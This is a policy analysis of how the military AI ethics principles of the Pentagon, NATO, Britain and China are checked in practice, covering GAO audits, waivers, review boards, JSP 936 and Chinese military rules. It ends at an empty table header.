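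The inspector general's independence also has limits in practice. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate them.

GAO is more independent of the Pentagon, because it works for Congress and the Secretary can't dismiss its head. But the Pentagon can accept a GAO recommendation and then take years to act on it. For example, the Pentagon agreed to bring testers into the planning of new weapons, but doesn't expect to finish changing its acquisition policies until January 2028.

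### What Congress learns

Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to report more about the directive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, trace this through three annual defence acts. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

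Section 1061 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. If the Deputy Secretary waived the radar drone's review on 1 March, the Pentagon would have to notify the committees by 31 March.

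This is the only rule that makes a departure from the senior review visible outside the Pentagon soon after it happens. But the drone could already be in use when the notice arrives, and the public sees the notice only if someone releases it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if it extends the waiver beyond the expected date. The largest gap is that if a manager classifies the drone as semi-autonomous, it doesn't need the review, so no waiver or notice is required.

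Section 1533 of the same act also requires a team led by the chief AI officer to develop a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles". The method is due in June 2027, and the team must assess the major systems by January 2028. Congress set no pass mark for these assessments. It defined "major" systems as those with at least 500 users a year within the Pentagon, a threshold that could include an office assistant but would exclude targeting software with forty operators.

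The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027, completed on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's senior review into law. It would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to let people supervise them, step in and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how the weapons selected targets. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, giving auditors a record of how systems behave in service, not just of what their designers planned.

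The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, so its supporters evidently don't see checks as a way to stop these weapons. It would also give more work to the test office that the Pentagon wants to shrink. It does not directly address waivers, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether waivers would remain. The House committee's looser draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force.

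Both texts were still committee drafts in July 2026. Congress usually passes the final defence act in December, and provisions often change or disappear before then.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, S.4697, is the clearest attempt to turn the principles into law. He introduced it on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, which based its own draft largely on a different bill, from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Schiff's bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

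The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles and the Pathway "as in effect on January 1, 2025". A later Secretary could rewrite the principles, but the legal duty would still refer to the January 2025 version. The Secretary would also have to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect.

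Other parts would supply some of the detail that the principles lack. The Pentagon would have to name an accountable commander for each attack or class of attacks, and keep records of the targeting data, the software's logic and the operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. An uncrewed weapon that lost its communications could not choose new targets by itself. An inspector could test the last rule on the radar drone in an afternoon by cutting its radio link and watching whether it kept searching.

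Individual members of Congress can also ask questions without waiting for a law. In a June 2026 letter, Arizona senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it protects civilians in host countries from autonomous weapons and how it stops adversaries from tricking those weapons into attacking friendly forces. A single senator can't compel an answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena or withhold money.

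### The strongest existing check on each principle

The table lists checks that already apply and leaves out the drafts before Congress. "Independent" means independent of the programme that builds the system.

| Principle | Strongest existing check | Is the checker independent? | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Senior review of whether training and controls allow appropriate human judgment | Yes, but all the reviewers belong to the Pentagon | Semi-autonomous weapons, exempt weapons, and software that only suggests targets |
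| Equitable | Senior review of whether the AI will be consistent with the principles; for other systems, the voluntary toolkit | Yes for the review, no for the toolkit | Almost everything except autonomous weapons, at least until the assessments due by 2028 |
| Traceable | Audits by GAO or the inspector general, who can ask for the documentation | Yes | Any project the auditors do not pick |
| Reliable | Operational testing, with a report to Congress before the largest programmes enter full production | Yes, where the test office has oversight | Smaller programmes, and updates that nobody retests |
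| Governable | Operational tests of the off switch, and senior review of the procedures for using it | Partly, since the services run most tests of their own weapons | Failures under conditions that the testers did not try, such as jamming |

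## What can be checked at NATO and in China

Nearly every outside check on the Pentagon's AI depends on Congress, which can order audits, withhold money and demand notice of waivers. No legislature has such powers over NATO, where each ally's forces answer to their own government and parliament. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party.

### NATO's review board

NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022, the year after it published its six principles. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

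The board's first task was to write practical tools for following the principles, including a certification standard. It also guides the staff who run NATO's own AI projects and gives allies a place to compare methods. NATO expects the people in charge of those projects to periodically assess whether they are following the principles. The Pentagon's AI Assurance Toolkit is likewise a "self-evaluation resource", according to Tradewind AI, a site that helps the Pentagon buy AI.

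Self-assessment takes few resources, and the people who built a system know it best, but a manager who wants to deliver on time has little reason to report that a stop command failed. NATO also instructed the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, and the manager could quote that instruction if the board proposed another test.

The board's published mandate does not let it inspect a system, demand records or stop a project. If an ally bought the radar-hunting drone that nobody can call back, the board could offer a toolkit, but the ally could ignore it, because allies take up the board's advice "on a voluntary basis".

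NATO as a whole could do little more. Its founding treaty has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and allies decide by consensus, so an ally could veto its own punishment. Other allies could still act individually, for example by refusing to share data with the drone's operators.

Some of NATO's older technical standards are partly self-enforcing. If one army's radios can't connect to another's, soldiers find out at the next joint exercise. But they would not learn from an exercise that a drone's makers had kept poor records of its training data.

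### The missing certification standard

The certification standard was supposed to supply some of the missing detail. The board began work on it on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) announced that it would be ready by the end of that year. It would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", particularly on governability, traceability and reliability. The wording of these three principles also gives an inspector the most to check.

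NATO missed the deadline. The board was still developing the standard in November 2024, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). In its revised 2024 AI strategy, NATO called for "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools, but the strategy's public summary mentions no finished certification standard. As of early December 2026, no finished version appears to be public. NATO may have completed one for internal use, but manufacturers and voters can't hold anyone to an unpublished standard.

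NATO's staff have to comply with the standard only "once issued", so until then the published scheme relies on project managers assessing themselves. One innocent explanation for the delay is that the technology was changing while the board was writing. ChatGPT had appeared only ten weeks before the board's February meeting.

Even a finished standard would have limits, because NATO planned it as a process standard, which covers how a team works rather than how well its product performs. Under this standard, an assessor might ask whether engineers had tested image-recognition software on snow-covered vehicles and recorded the results. A performance standard would require the software to recognise, say, 95% of them. A process standard suits an alliance that uses very different systems, but a team could follow every step and still field software that seldom recognised vehicles in snow.

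### What NATO owns and what its members own

NATO itself owns fairly little equipment: a fleet of surveillance aircraft, five large reconnaissance drones based in Sicily, and the networks and software of its headquarters, including a version of Maven that it bought in 2025. For these systems, NATO can order its own staff to follow the principles.

The International Board of Auditors for NATO, whose members come from national audit offices, also provides a partial outside check. It examines the accounts and performance of NATO bodies and reports to the allies' representatives. It could ask whether project managers had completed their self-assessments and whether the evidence supported them, but it has no authority over an ally's own forces.

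NATO's members own nearly all of the alliance's weapons. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO promised to apply the principles to those systems, partly through the review board. But checking whether operators can switch off the alliance's armed drones would mean examining up to 31 national militaries, because Iceland, one of the 32 members, has none. The principles allow for this, since NATO accepts verification done only by individual members.

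### Britain turns principles into orders

Britain shows how far a single NATO ally can go beyond publishing principles. Its Ministry of Defence published five AI principles in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it issued a directive, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. The directive covers nearly all the AI the ministry develops or uses, from targeting software to personnel systems, but not search engines or low-risk office tools.

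The directive's rules on reliability are much easier to check than the Pentagon's or NATO's. The Ministry of Defence requires each team to set its own performance targets for the conditions in which its system will operate, then demonstrate that the system meets them. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more confidence the tests must provide. An inspector can compare the test results with the targets, but someone also has to review the targets, because a team could choose easy ones.

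The directive also applies the principle of responsibility by requiring the team to document, for every agreed use of a system, where people are involved and who is accountable. If the use changes, the team must examine both questions again. An inspector who found a surveillance drone carrying out strikes could therefore cite the missing or outdated document as a breach in itself.

**Who approves a system** depends on a rating of its ethical risk. Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to a minister. Minor risks stay within the command or agency concerned. But the rating covers only the risk that would remain if all safeguards were "working as intended". A team could add a thirty-minute timer to the radar drone, assume that the timer never fails, and send the drone to a lower level for approval. The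 ministry might catch this because it singles out weapons for special attention, but the rating still gives managers a reason to be optimistic about their safeguards.

Ministry staff must halt the development or use of any system that presents unacceptable ethical risks until they can manage those risks. NATO's principles contain no requirement as strong. Unlike China's proposal at the UN, however, the ministry's policy does not rule out particular kinds of weapon. The ministry states that compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does, and that most concepts could probably be delivered responsibly. The radar drone might therefore pass after some changes.

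**Exceptions to a "must"** make breaches harder to show. The ministry accepts that some AI can't meet every requirement and lets teams tailor the rules if they assess and manage the added risk. In a cover note, it described the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state" and told teams that fall short to plan a route to compliance. An inspector who found an unmet requirement would have to check whether the team had such a plan before calling it a breach.

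### Who checks JSP 936

The main checkers are Responsible AI Senior Officers, one in each of 17 organisations, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the Ministry of Defence's weapons-buying agency. They make sure their organisation has suitable procedures. According to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), they "do not act as developers, testers, or certifiers" of AI. Each organisation's leaders must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement backed by "auditable evidence".

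The public part of the directive names no outside auditor for that evidence. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have independent ethics assurance, but this is only a recommendation. Parliamentary committees and the National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, could investigate. However, the ministry describes assurance as passing from its senior leaders to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". If Parliament relied on that route, it would hear about the radar drone only after the Army and the ministry had each decided what to pass on.

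*Laying the Groundwork* is the ministry's public summary of the first annual statements. It describes responsible AI in the ministry as being at a "formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The summary concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but this conclusion relies on the organisations' own statements. It names no weapon and gives no count of risk assessments, refusals or halted projects. The ministry promises to act on the summary's recommendations, but the published version does not list them.

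Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts good data on courses and poor data on results. A young programme would produce much the same data, though, because staff need training before they can do risk assessments. If reports from later years still give figures for courses but not for tests, the charge of decoupling will be harder to dismiss.

Outsiders can't fully check the ministry's reasoning either. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of cards on military AI ethics. A reader could know that the radar drone received a low rating but not whether the team followed the method.

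The Ministry of Defence has also used a panel of outside experts since 2021. It drew on them when writing its principles, and they included critics such as Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. But the ministry gave the panel no power to make decisions. The panel was supposed to meet several times a year, yet ten months passed between its February and December 2025 meetings. According to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), members asked to meet more often. They also suggested that doctrine could cover how units track the many small decisions influenced by different AI systems, to make traceability more useful in practice.

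The ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, according to Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). The campaign group, which opposes military AI, adds that ministers exempted a new £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development from "standard financial and procedural controls". These exemptions may not extend to JSP 936, but the directive constrains only the projects it covers, so the ministry should say whether the taskforce has to follow it. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, also sees secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors as threats to human control.

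Britain's directive could also allow some checking of other allies' AI. Before British forces use foreign AI, the senior officer responsible must be satisfied that it meets British policy. An American supplier might then have to hand over test records that NATO's review board could not demand. The rule for exports is weaker, because the officer only "should" make sure, as far as possible, that foreign buyers will use British AI in line with that policy.

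In JSP 936, the ministry states that Defence must behave ethically and "must also be seen to be ethical", and calls for as much transparency as security allows. The directive is therefore partly a legitimacy signal, but it also requires work, documents and named officers, which an insincere ministry would find harder to copy than a list of principles.

### China's statements since 2021

China does not appear to have published any counterpart to JSP 936 for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its public statements on military AI come mostly from diplomats.

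In April 2025 China sent the UN its views on military AI in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The submission calls for a "people-centered approach" and repeats that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", as China's defence ministry did again in March 2026. It cites China's 2021 position paper but does not repeat two of the demands in that paper that are easiest to check: that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and that countries establish an accountability mechanism.

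China did add one idea that would be easy to check, a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk. If the PLA had such a system, an inspector could ask which level the radar drone belonged to and which tests that level required. In 2021 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already asked countries to regulate military AI in tiers and to avoid using it prematurely where the consequences could be serious. But China did not disclose in either document whether the PLA sorts its own weapons this way. It left domestic rules to each country's "national conditions".

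### Civilian rules and the military exception

China has stricter rules for civilian AI than most countries. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes a combination of binding laws and ethical principles that puts collective well-being, social stability and national security ahead of individual autonomy. Rules with those priorities might not restrain a weapon that the government considered vital to national security.

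China's most relevant civilian rules are the trial measures for ethics review of science and technology that took effect in December 2023. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do ethically sensitive work on AI must set up review committees that include at least one member from outside the institution. Some projects need a second review by other experts. These include work on highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks, a description that would fit an autonomous weapon.

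It isn't clear whether the measures apply to weapons. They are not purely civilian, because one of the ten organisations that issued them was the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA. A university laboratory that wrote software for a military drone might have to consult its committee. But the measures assign responsibility mainly to civilian institutions, and the CMC's role in issuing them doesn't show that a weapons programme or a combat unit has to consult a committee too.

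Other Chinese laws explicitly separate military rules from civilian ones. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law leave the protection of military networks and military data to rules made by the Central Military Commission (CMC), and the Audit Law lets the CMC write the rules for auditing the armed forces. Under the Legislation Law, the CMC also issues regulations that apply within the armed forces and sets the procedure for making them. A detailed order on human control of drones could therefore exist without any outsider having read it.

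Some Chinese military rules become public in outline. In February 2022 state media announced new regulations on testing military equipment, under which weapons go through performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. The announcement is good evidence that the PLA has a general procedure for checking reliability, which any army needs if its weapons are to work. It does not show whether testers examine how an operator would stop a drone or what happens if the drone fails.

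China is also a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. That rule binds China whatever its AI papers contain, but it does not require states to publish their findings.

### The Party's own inspectors

The Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Communist Party leader Xi Jinping, commands China's armed forces. It is formally two bodies, one of the Party and one of the state, with the same members. Political commissars share authority with commanders in the units below it. A Foreign Ministry promise applies to a drone operator only if the CMC, or an officer under it, turns the promise into an order.

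The CMC has its own audit office and discipline inspection commission to find misconduct in the PLA, and military prosecutors can bring soldiers before military courts. Under China's criminal law, a soldier who breaks the rules on using weapons and causes a serious accident can go to prison for up to seven years. A drone operator who ignored an order to supervise an attack might face that charge, but outsiders can't see whether such an order exists.

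These inspectors can investigate very senior officials. In June 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the PLA's equipment department, and accused him of bribery. In its announcement, the Party did not say whether any weapons tests had been skipped. Inspectors looking for bribes could also find a falsified test report, but the Party would decide whether to disclose it.

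All these inspectors belong to the system they inspect, as do the Pentagon officials who review autonomous weapons. China and the United States differ more in how their militaries are overseen from outside. China's constitution makes the chairman of the CMC responsible to the National People's Congress, the legislature, and charges the legislature's standing committee with overseeing the CMC. But it doesn't require the CMC to report to the legislature on its work, as it does the civilian government. A Chinese deputy who wanted to know whether the radar drone could be recalled would have far less information to draw on than an American senator, who can read GAO's public audits.

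### What Chinese experts write

Some Chinese-hosted proposals are stricter than the government's. The Defense AI and Arms Control Network's *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence*, a 15-point draft, would ban all use of lethal autonomous weapons. It appears on a website associated with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The draft asks for "meaningful human control" and warns against overloading the people who exercise it. An operator who must approve a target every few seconds may have only nominal control. The draft also calls for strict technical and ethical assessments and for ways to trace responsibility. The network does not speak for the government, and the draft doesn't bind the PLA.

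Engineers and officers also discuss the technology's faults in print. For a 2024 CSET report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that defence experts described several technological obstacles to military AI. Such articles suggest that some people inside the system notice problems, though they are not audits.

Foreign scholars face the same limits as rival governments. Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode, who wrote a 2023 article on Chinese practices of human-machine interaction in weaponised AI, could compare public statements with public information about weapons. Such research can show that a new drone seems to need less human involvement than diplomats have called for, but not whether an operator followed a classified order.

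### What silence can and cannot show

Outsiders see no check on the PLA's AI, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a secretive military would probably hide even a good internal check. Suppose an observer starts by thinking it equally likely that the PLA does or does not check that humans control its AI. If a military like the PLA would hide such a check 90% of the time, seeing none should lower the observer's estimate that one exists only from 50% to 47%.

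Finding no published check from Britain would be much more informative, because its ministry publishes so much. If the ministry would hide a check only 20% of the time, finding none should lower the same estimate to 17%. The probabilities are invented, but the difference between them is realistic.

Still, rivals have no reason to rely on Chinese checks they can't see, and will probably plan for the possibility that those checks don't exist. The CMC could confirm that an order on human control exists and name the office responsible for it without revealing how China's weapons work. Britain did something similar when it published JSP 936 with a placeholder in place of references to internal rules. Such a statement would not verify anything by itself, but it would give other governments a specific claim to ask about.

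### The Pentagon, NATO and China compared

Britain has its own column because NATO leaves its members' weapons to national rules. Other allies may have weaker rules or stronger ones.

| | Pentagon | NATO's own systems | Britain, one ally | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Yes for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; mostly general memoranda for other AI | Self-assessment now; certification once NATO issues the standard | Yes, JSP 936, though teams can tailor it | General rules on weapons and testing; no public order that applies the AI papers to the PLA |
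| Independent checker | GAO, and to a lesser degree the inspector general | NATO's board of auditors, if it chooses to look | The National Audit Office and Parliament, if they choose to look | None visible outside the Party and the CMC |
| Public reporting | GAO's audits, on a sample of projects | Strategies and mandates, but apparently no project assessments | An overview that names no weapons | Diplomatic papers and outlines of some rules |
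| Sanction | Reviewers can refuse a weapon and Congress can cut its funding | Managers can stop a project | Staff must halt a system with unacceptable risks | Party discipline and military courts, with no AI case visible |

The Pentagon is subject to more independent checking and public reporting than NATO or China, but its AI principles are only a small part of the reason. Congress created GAO in 1921, and GAO could audit the Pentagon's software even without the five principles. The principles give GAO's auditors a standard to measure the software against. NATO's auditors could use NATO's principles in the same way for the few systems NATO owns. In China, any auditor who does this works for the CMC, and the public doesn't see the results.

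## What audits and internal reviews have found

In a two-year audit dated 14 October 2026, GAO compared Pentagon projects with the six Responsible AI tenets of 2021, which are no more binding than the five principles. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the audit's evidence on individual projects came from a survey that ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025.

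GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, and one official answered for each project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, lists the ten: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Their projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

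### Ten officials' answers

NPR reported that most of the teams had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets, though the more specific answers show how broad that phrase is.

| Subject | Answers | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies to oversee AI | Nine of the ten organisations had set them up in guidance or begun to | Whether these bodies have ever stopped a project |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance | How thorough the activities are |
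| Requirements that match the tenets | Four officials reported a lack of them | Whether their projects had none or too few |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know | Who will do it and who will pay |
| Risks in operation | Six had identified some, four had not | How hard each team looked |

News reports differ on what four officials said about the requirements for their projects. According to NPR, they said the requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that some were and some weren't. According to EconoTimes, they said that none of the requirements matched the tenets.

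Even the milder version is worrying, because engineers and testers both work from a project's list of requirements. If the list for a radar-hunting drone doesn't mention a stop command, the drone could pass its tests without anyone trying to stop it. But there are innocent explanations. Some projects were at an early stage, as Czyz told NPR, and may not have had a full list yet. An official might also have answered "no" for a drone whose list did include a stop command, because whoever wrote the list had included it for ordinary safety and had never read the tenets.

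The answers about risk are even harder to interpret. A team that has identified risks may be running a more dangerous project than a team that hasn't, or it may just have looked more carefully.

Officials have reasons to make their projects look good, so their admissions are more convincing than their assurances. The three who didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems gained nothing by saying so, although a colleague may have had a plan they hadn't heard about. The seven who expected monitoring were making a forecast that nobody can check until the systems are in service.

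### Ten projects out of at least 378

GAO warned that its ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO would need a random sample of about 77 of the 378 projects the Pentagon had counted to estimate the share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The survey also included one project from each organisation, so an organisation with a hundred projects counted the same as one with two.

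A random sample must be drawn from a complete list, which the Pentagon doesn't seem to have. Its officials told GAO that the true total was probably higher than 378, according to EconoTimes. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), most federal agencies have to keep and publish an inventory of how they use AI, but the Pentagon does not have to. GAO picked the Pentagon cases for that study from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The public therefore can't look up how the Pentagon uses AI, as it can for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

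Secrecy makes checking harder inside the Pentagon too. When GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities, officials said later phases would fix this. GAO's published report was itself a trimmed version of a sensitive one. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said in the 2025 survey that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A team building a secret targeting system might therefore be unable to open the Pentagon's toolkit on its classified network.

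Still, if the Pentagon said that every AI project builds the tenets into its requirements, one accurate answer to the contrary would be enough to refute it, and GAO received four among its ten cases. The survey does not refute officials' 2020 promise that the Pentagon would not field any system that fell short of the principles, because that promise was about systems in service and some of the surveyed projects were far from being fielded.

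The answers are also more than a year old. Officials gave them before the January 2026 strategy, in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to speed up its use of AI. Teams may since have dropped some of the monitoring they had planned, or finished some of the work they had barely started.

### Empty posts and an idle council

GAO's findings about the central AI office depend less on officials' opinions of the tenets. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Three were filled in February 2026, a figure that anyone with access to the staff list could check. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring.

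The Pentagon did assign some staff to its principles, so the vacancies don't prove bad faith. But they lasted while the Pentagon was calling for AI in every part of the force, and leaders who badly wanted the division to succeed could have filled them. The test office also has a staffing problem. GAO found that after the 2025 cuts, the office had less capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list, and each remaining staff member had to cover more of them.

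The Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum for this work since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that four organisations told GAO they had run into problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force was building its own structure for overseeing AI at the time and had trouble finding out what others were doing. That it kept working on oversight without the council counts slightly in the Pentagon's favour. GAO's survey overlapped with the end of the gap, so the answers may describe an unusually bad year.

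The Pentagon was also behind its own schedule. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), it had aimed to finish 56% of the 64 lines of effort in its 2022 plan by the end of fiscal 2024, 76% by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026. By April 2026, a year and a half after fiscal 2024 ended, it had finished 35 of them, or about 55%, which was one short of the fiscal 2024 target.

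Bureaucracy Times adds that the AI office counted finished tasks but had no way to measure how well Responsible AI was being put into practice. Even if the office had finished all 64 tasks, it would not have known whether operators could stop their drones more reliably than before. Decoupling would produce this kind of record, and so might a new programme, but this one was almost four years old.

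### What happens after the Pentagon agrees

In October 2026, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's AI office give the council a charter setting out its members' roles and how often it meets, and that the office address the Responsible AI Division's need for staff. The Pentagon agreed by email to both recommendations. According to NPR, it had carried out neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published them.

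The Pentagon's response to earlier GAO recommendations is better evidence. In 2022 it agreed to all seven that GAO made about its AI strategies, inventory and collaboration, and GAO has since closed six of them as implemented. The Pentagon did follow up on its agreement, but mostly by producing documents. GAO had asked for guidance that included performance indicators for AI activities, and it closed that recommendation after the Pentagon published a strategy that promised to develop indicators, along with guidance on how to develop them. GAO had also asked for a plan to bring users onto a shared platform for developing AI. The Pentagon wrote a roadmap and later stopped supporting the platform, but GAO counted the recommendation as implemented because other tools were meeting the same need.

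The seventh recommendation, the one most likely to cause arguments inside the Pentagon, is still open. GAO wanted guidance on who is responsible for what when the services and agencies work together on AI. The AI office issued its own charter in November 2024, but when the Pentagon reorganised the office in August 2025, the office still had not published the directive that was supposed to assign those roles. GAO's 2026 request for a council charter partly overlaps with this recommendation.

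The Pentagon has also been slow to identify its AI staff, and until it does, it will struggle to say how many more it needs. In December 2023 GAO asked for a timeline for defining and identifying this workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025 it had given GAO no further update.

### When the vendor has the evidence

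Much of the information an auditor would need belongs to companies. Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force official told GAO that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A military service can't keep the Pentagon's promise of traceability if its contract doesn't give it the right to see this information.

GAO called for department-wide guidance on buying AI in June 2023. Maven shows the problems unclear contracts can cause. According to GAO's study of acquisitions, the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new capability as quickly as possible. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed. They also had trouble working out which data rights to buy, and still wanted more training after a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff.

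Maven's managers are now adding performance requirements before they award the next contracts. This brings the project closer to the Pentagon's principle of reliability, but it is weak evidence that the principle changed anything. The managers wanted to be able to judge what vendors deliver, as any sensible buyer would.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has tried to check the principles project by project. In 2022, 11 companies building prototypes for it tested a set of worksheets covering planning, development and deployment. Some companies' first answers were too short for anyone to judge whether the project complied, according to the unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. One company was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias because the explanation might reveal its algorithm. The unit resolved this by promising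 to keep the answers confidential and asking for the company's metrics instead of its source code.

The unit found monitoring after deployment much harder. In many cases the Pentagon lacked the staff or tools to check how a vendor's system was performing, so it relied on vendors to monitor themselves. The military customers rarely budgeted for anything better. The unit also knew of no AI audit of a deployed system by anyone in the defence enterprise. The problem predated 2025, when three officials told GAO that they didn't know whether anyone would monitor their projects.

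The unit counted the worksheet process as a success if someone identified and recorded a project's problems, whether or not anyone solved them. It never meant a completed worksheet to certify a system. It wanted vendors to report faults without fear of legal or contractual penalties. That policy makes honest answers more likely, but it also means that an inspector can't treat a full set of worksheets as proof that a drone is safe.

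Worksheets like these would not take long to fill in. The unit estimated two to six hours for each stage, though riskier projects could take longer. At that rate, three stages for all 378 counted Pentagon uses of AI would take about 2,300 to 6,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one to four people. Reviewing the answers takes more work. The unit had its own technical and ethics experts, and found the demand on staff considerable even for 11 companies. A division with three people could not do the same for hundreds of projects.

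The unit also noticed that companies with a good grasp of responsible AI tended to do better work overall. It suggested that buyers look for a responsible AI plan when comparing bids, although such plans are now as easy to generate as other ethics paperwork.

### Britain's senior officers report on themselves

The British report of October 2025 is an internal review, so no outside auditor chose its questions or cases. The senior officers whose statements the Ministry of Defence summarised had been in the role for less than a year, and a minority of their organisations said they weren't using AI yet.

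The report is most useful where it describes the ministry's weaknesses. The ministry admits that suppliers vary in quality, that its organisations need more consistent contract terms, and that some of them lack the maturity to be "intelligent customers" of AI. Every statement also mentioned a shortage of qualified people. In the United States, the Defense Innovation Unit said in 2022 that reviewing projects took scarce expertise, and officials at all five agencies in GAO's April 2026 study reported trouble getting access to experts. One such complaint would not prove much, since an office that wants a bigger budget has a reason to complain about staffing, but these reviewers had different employers and different reasons for writing.

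The reassuring findings warrant more caution. The ministry concludes that its organisations manage AI ethics in different ways, but that each approach is "appropriate to ethical risks held". It doesn't publish the risk ratings for individual systems, so readers can't check whether the approaches are appropriate. GAO's survey has many faults, but it does report how many officials gave the unfavourable answer.

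The ministry could publish something similar without naming a weapon. It recommends placing responsible AI officers in military units, whose duties could include reporting incidents involving AI. A yearly count of those incidents would give Parliament some idea of how the systems behave in use.

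## Conduct when the principles became costly

A military with time to spare will usually test its software whether or not it cares about ethics. Outsiders learn more when a test would delay a weapon that commanders want immediately. Suppose an observer thinks a military is equally likely to take its principles seriously or not, and a test would cause a three-month delay during a war. If 60% of serious militaries but only 10% of the others would still run the test, seeing it run should raise the observer's estimate that this military is serious from 50% to 86%.

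The cases that become public are probably not typical. Newspapers don't report it when a programme manager quietly accepts a delay to follow a principle, but a dispute over a principle can produce a long court record. A military that gives way on a principle once may have kept it many times when doing so was easier.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. In a six-page strategy (Department of War, 2026), he set up seven fast-moving projects, including one on AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

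Hegseth also changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. Since 2021 the term had referred to the six tenets. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he used it to demand that the models the Pentagon buys have no ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and no usage policies that could limit lawful military uses. Neither demand concerns test results, records, off switches or who is responsible for mistakes.

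Several of his instructions could affect the five principles.

| Instruction | Deadline | Principle most affected | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
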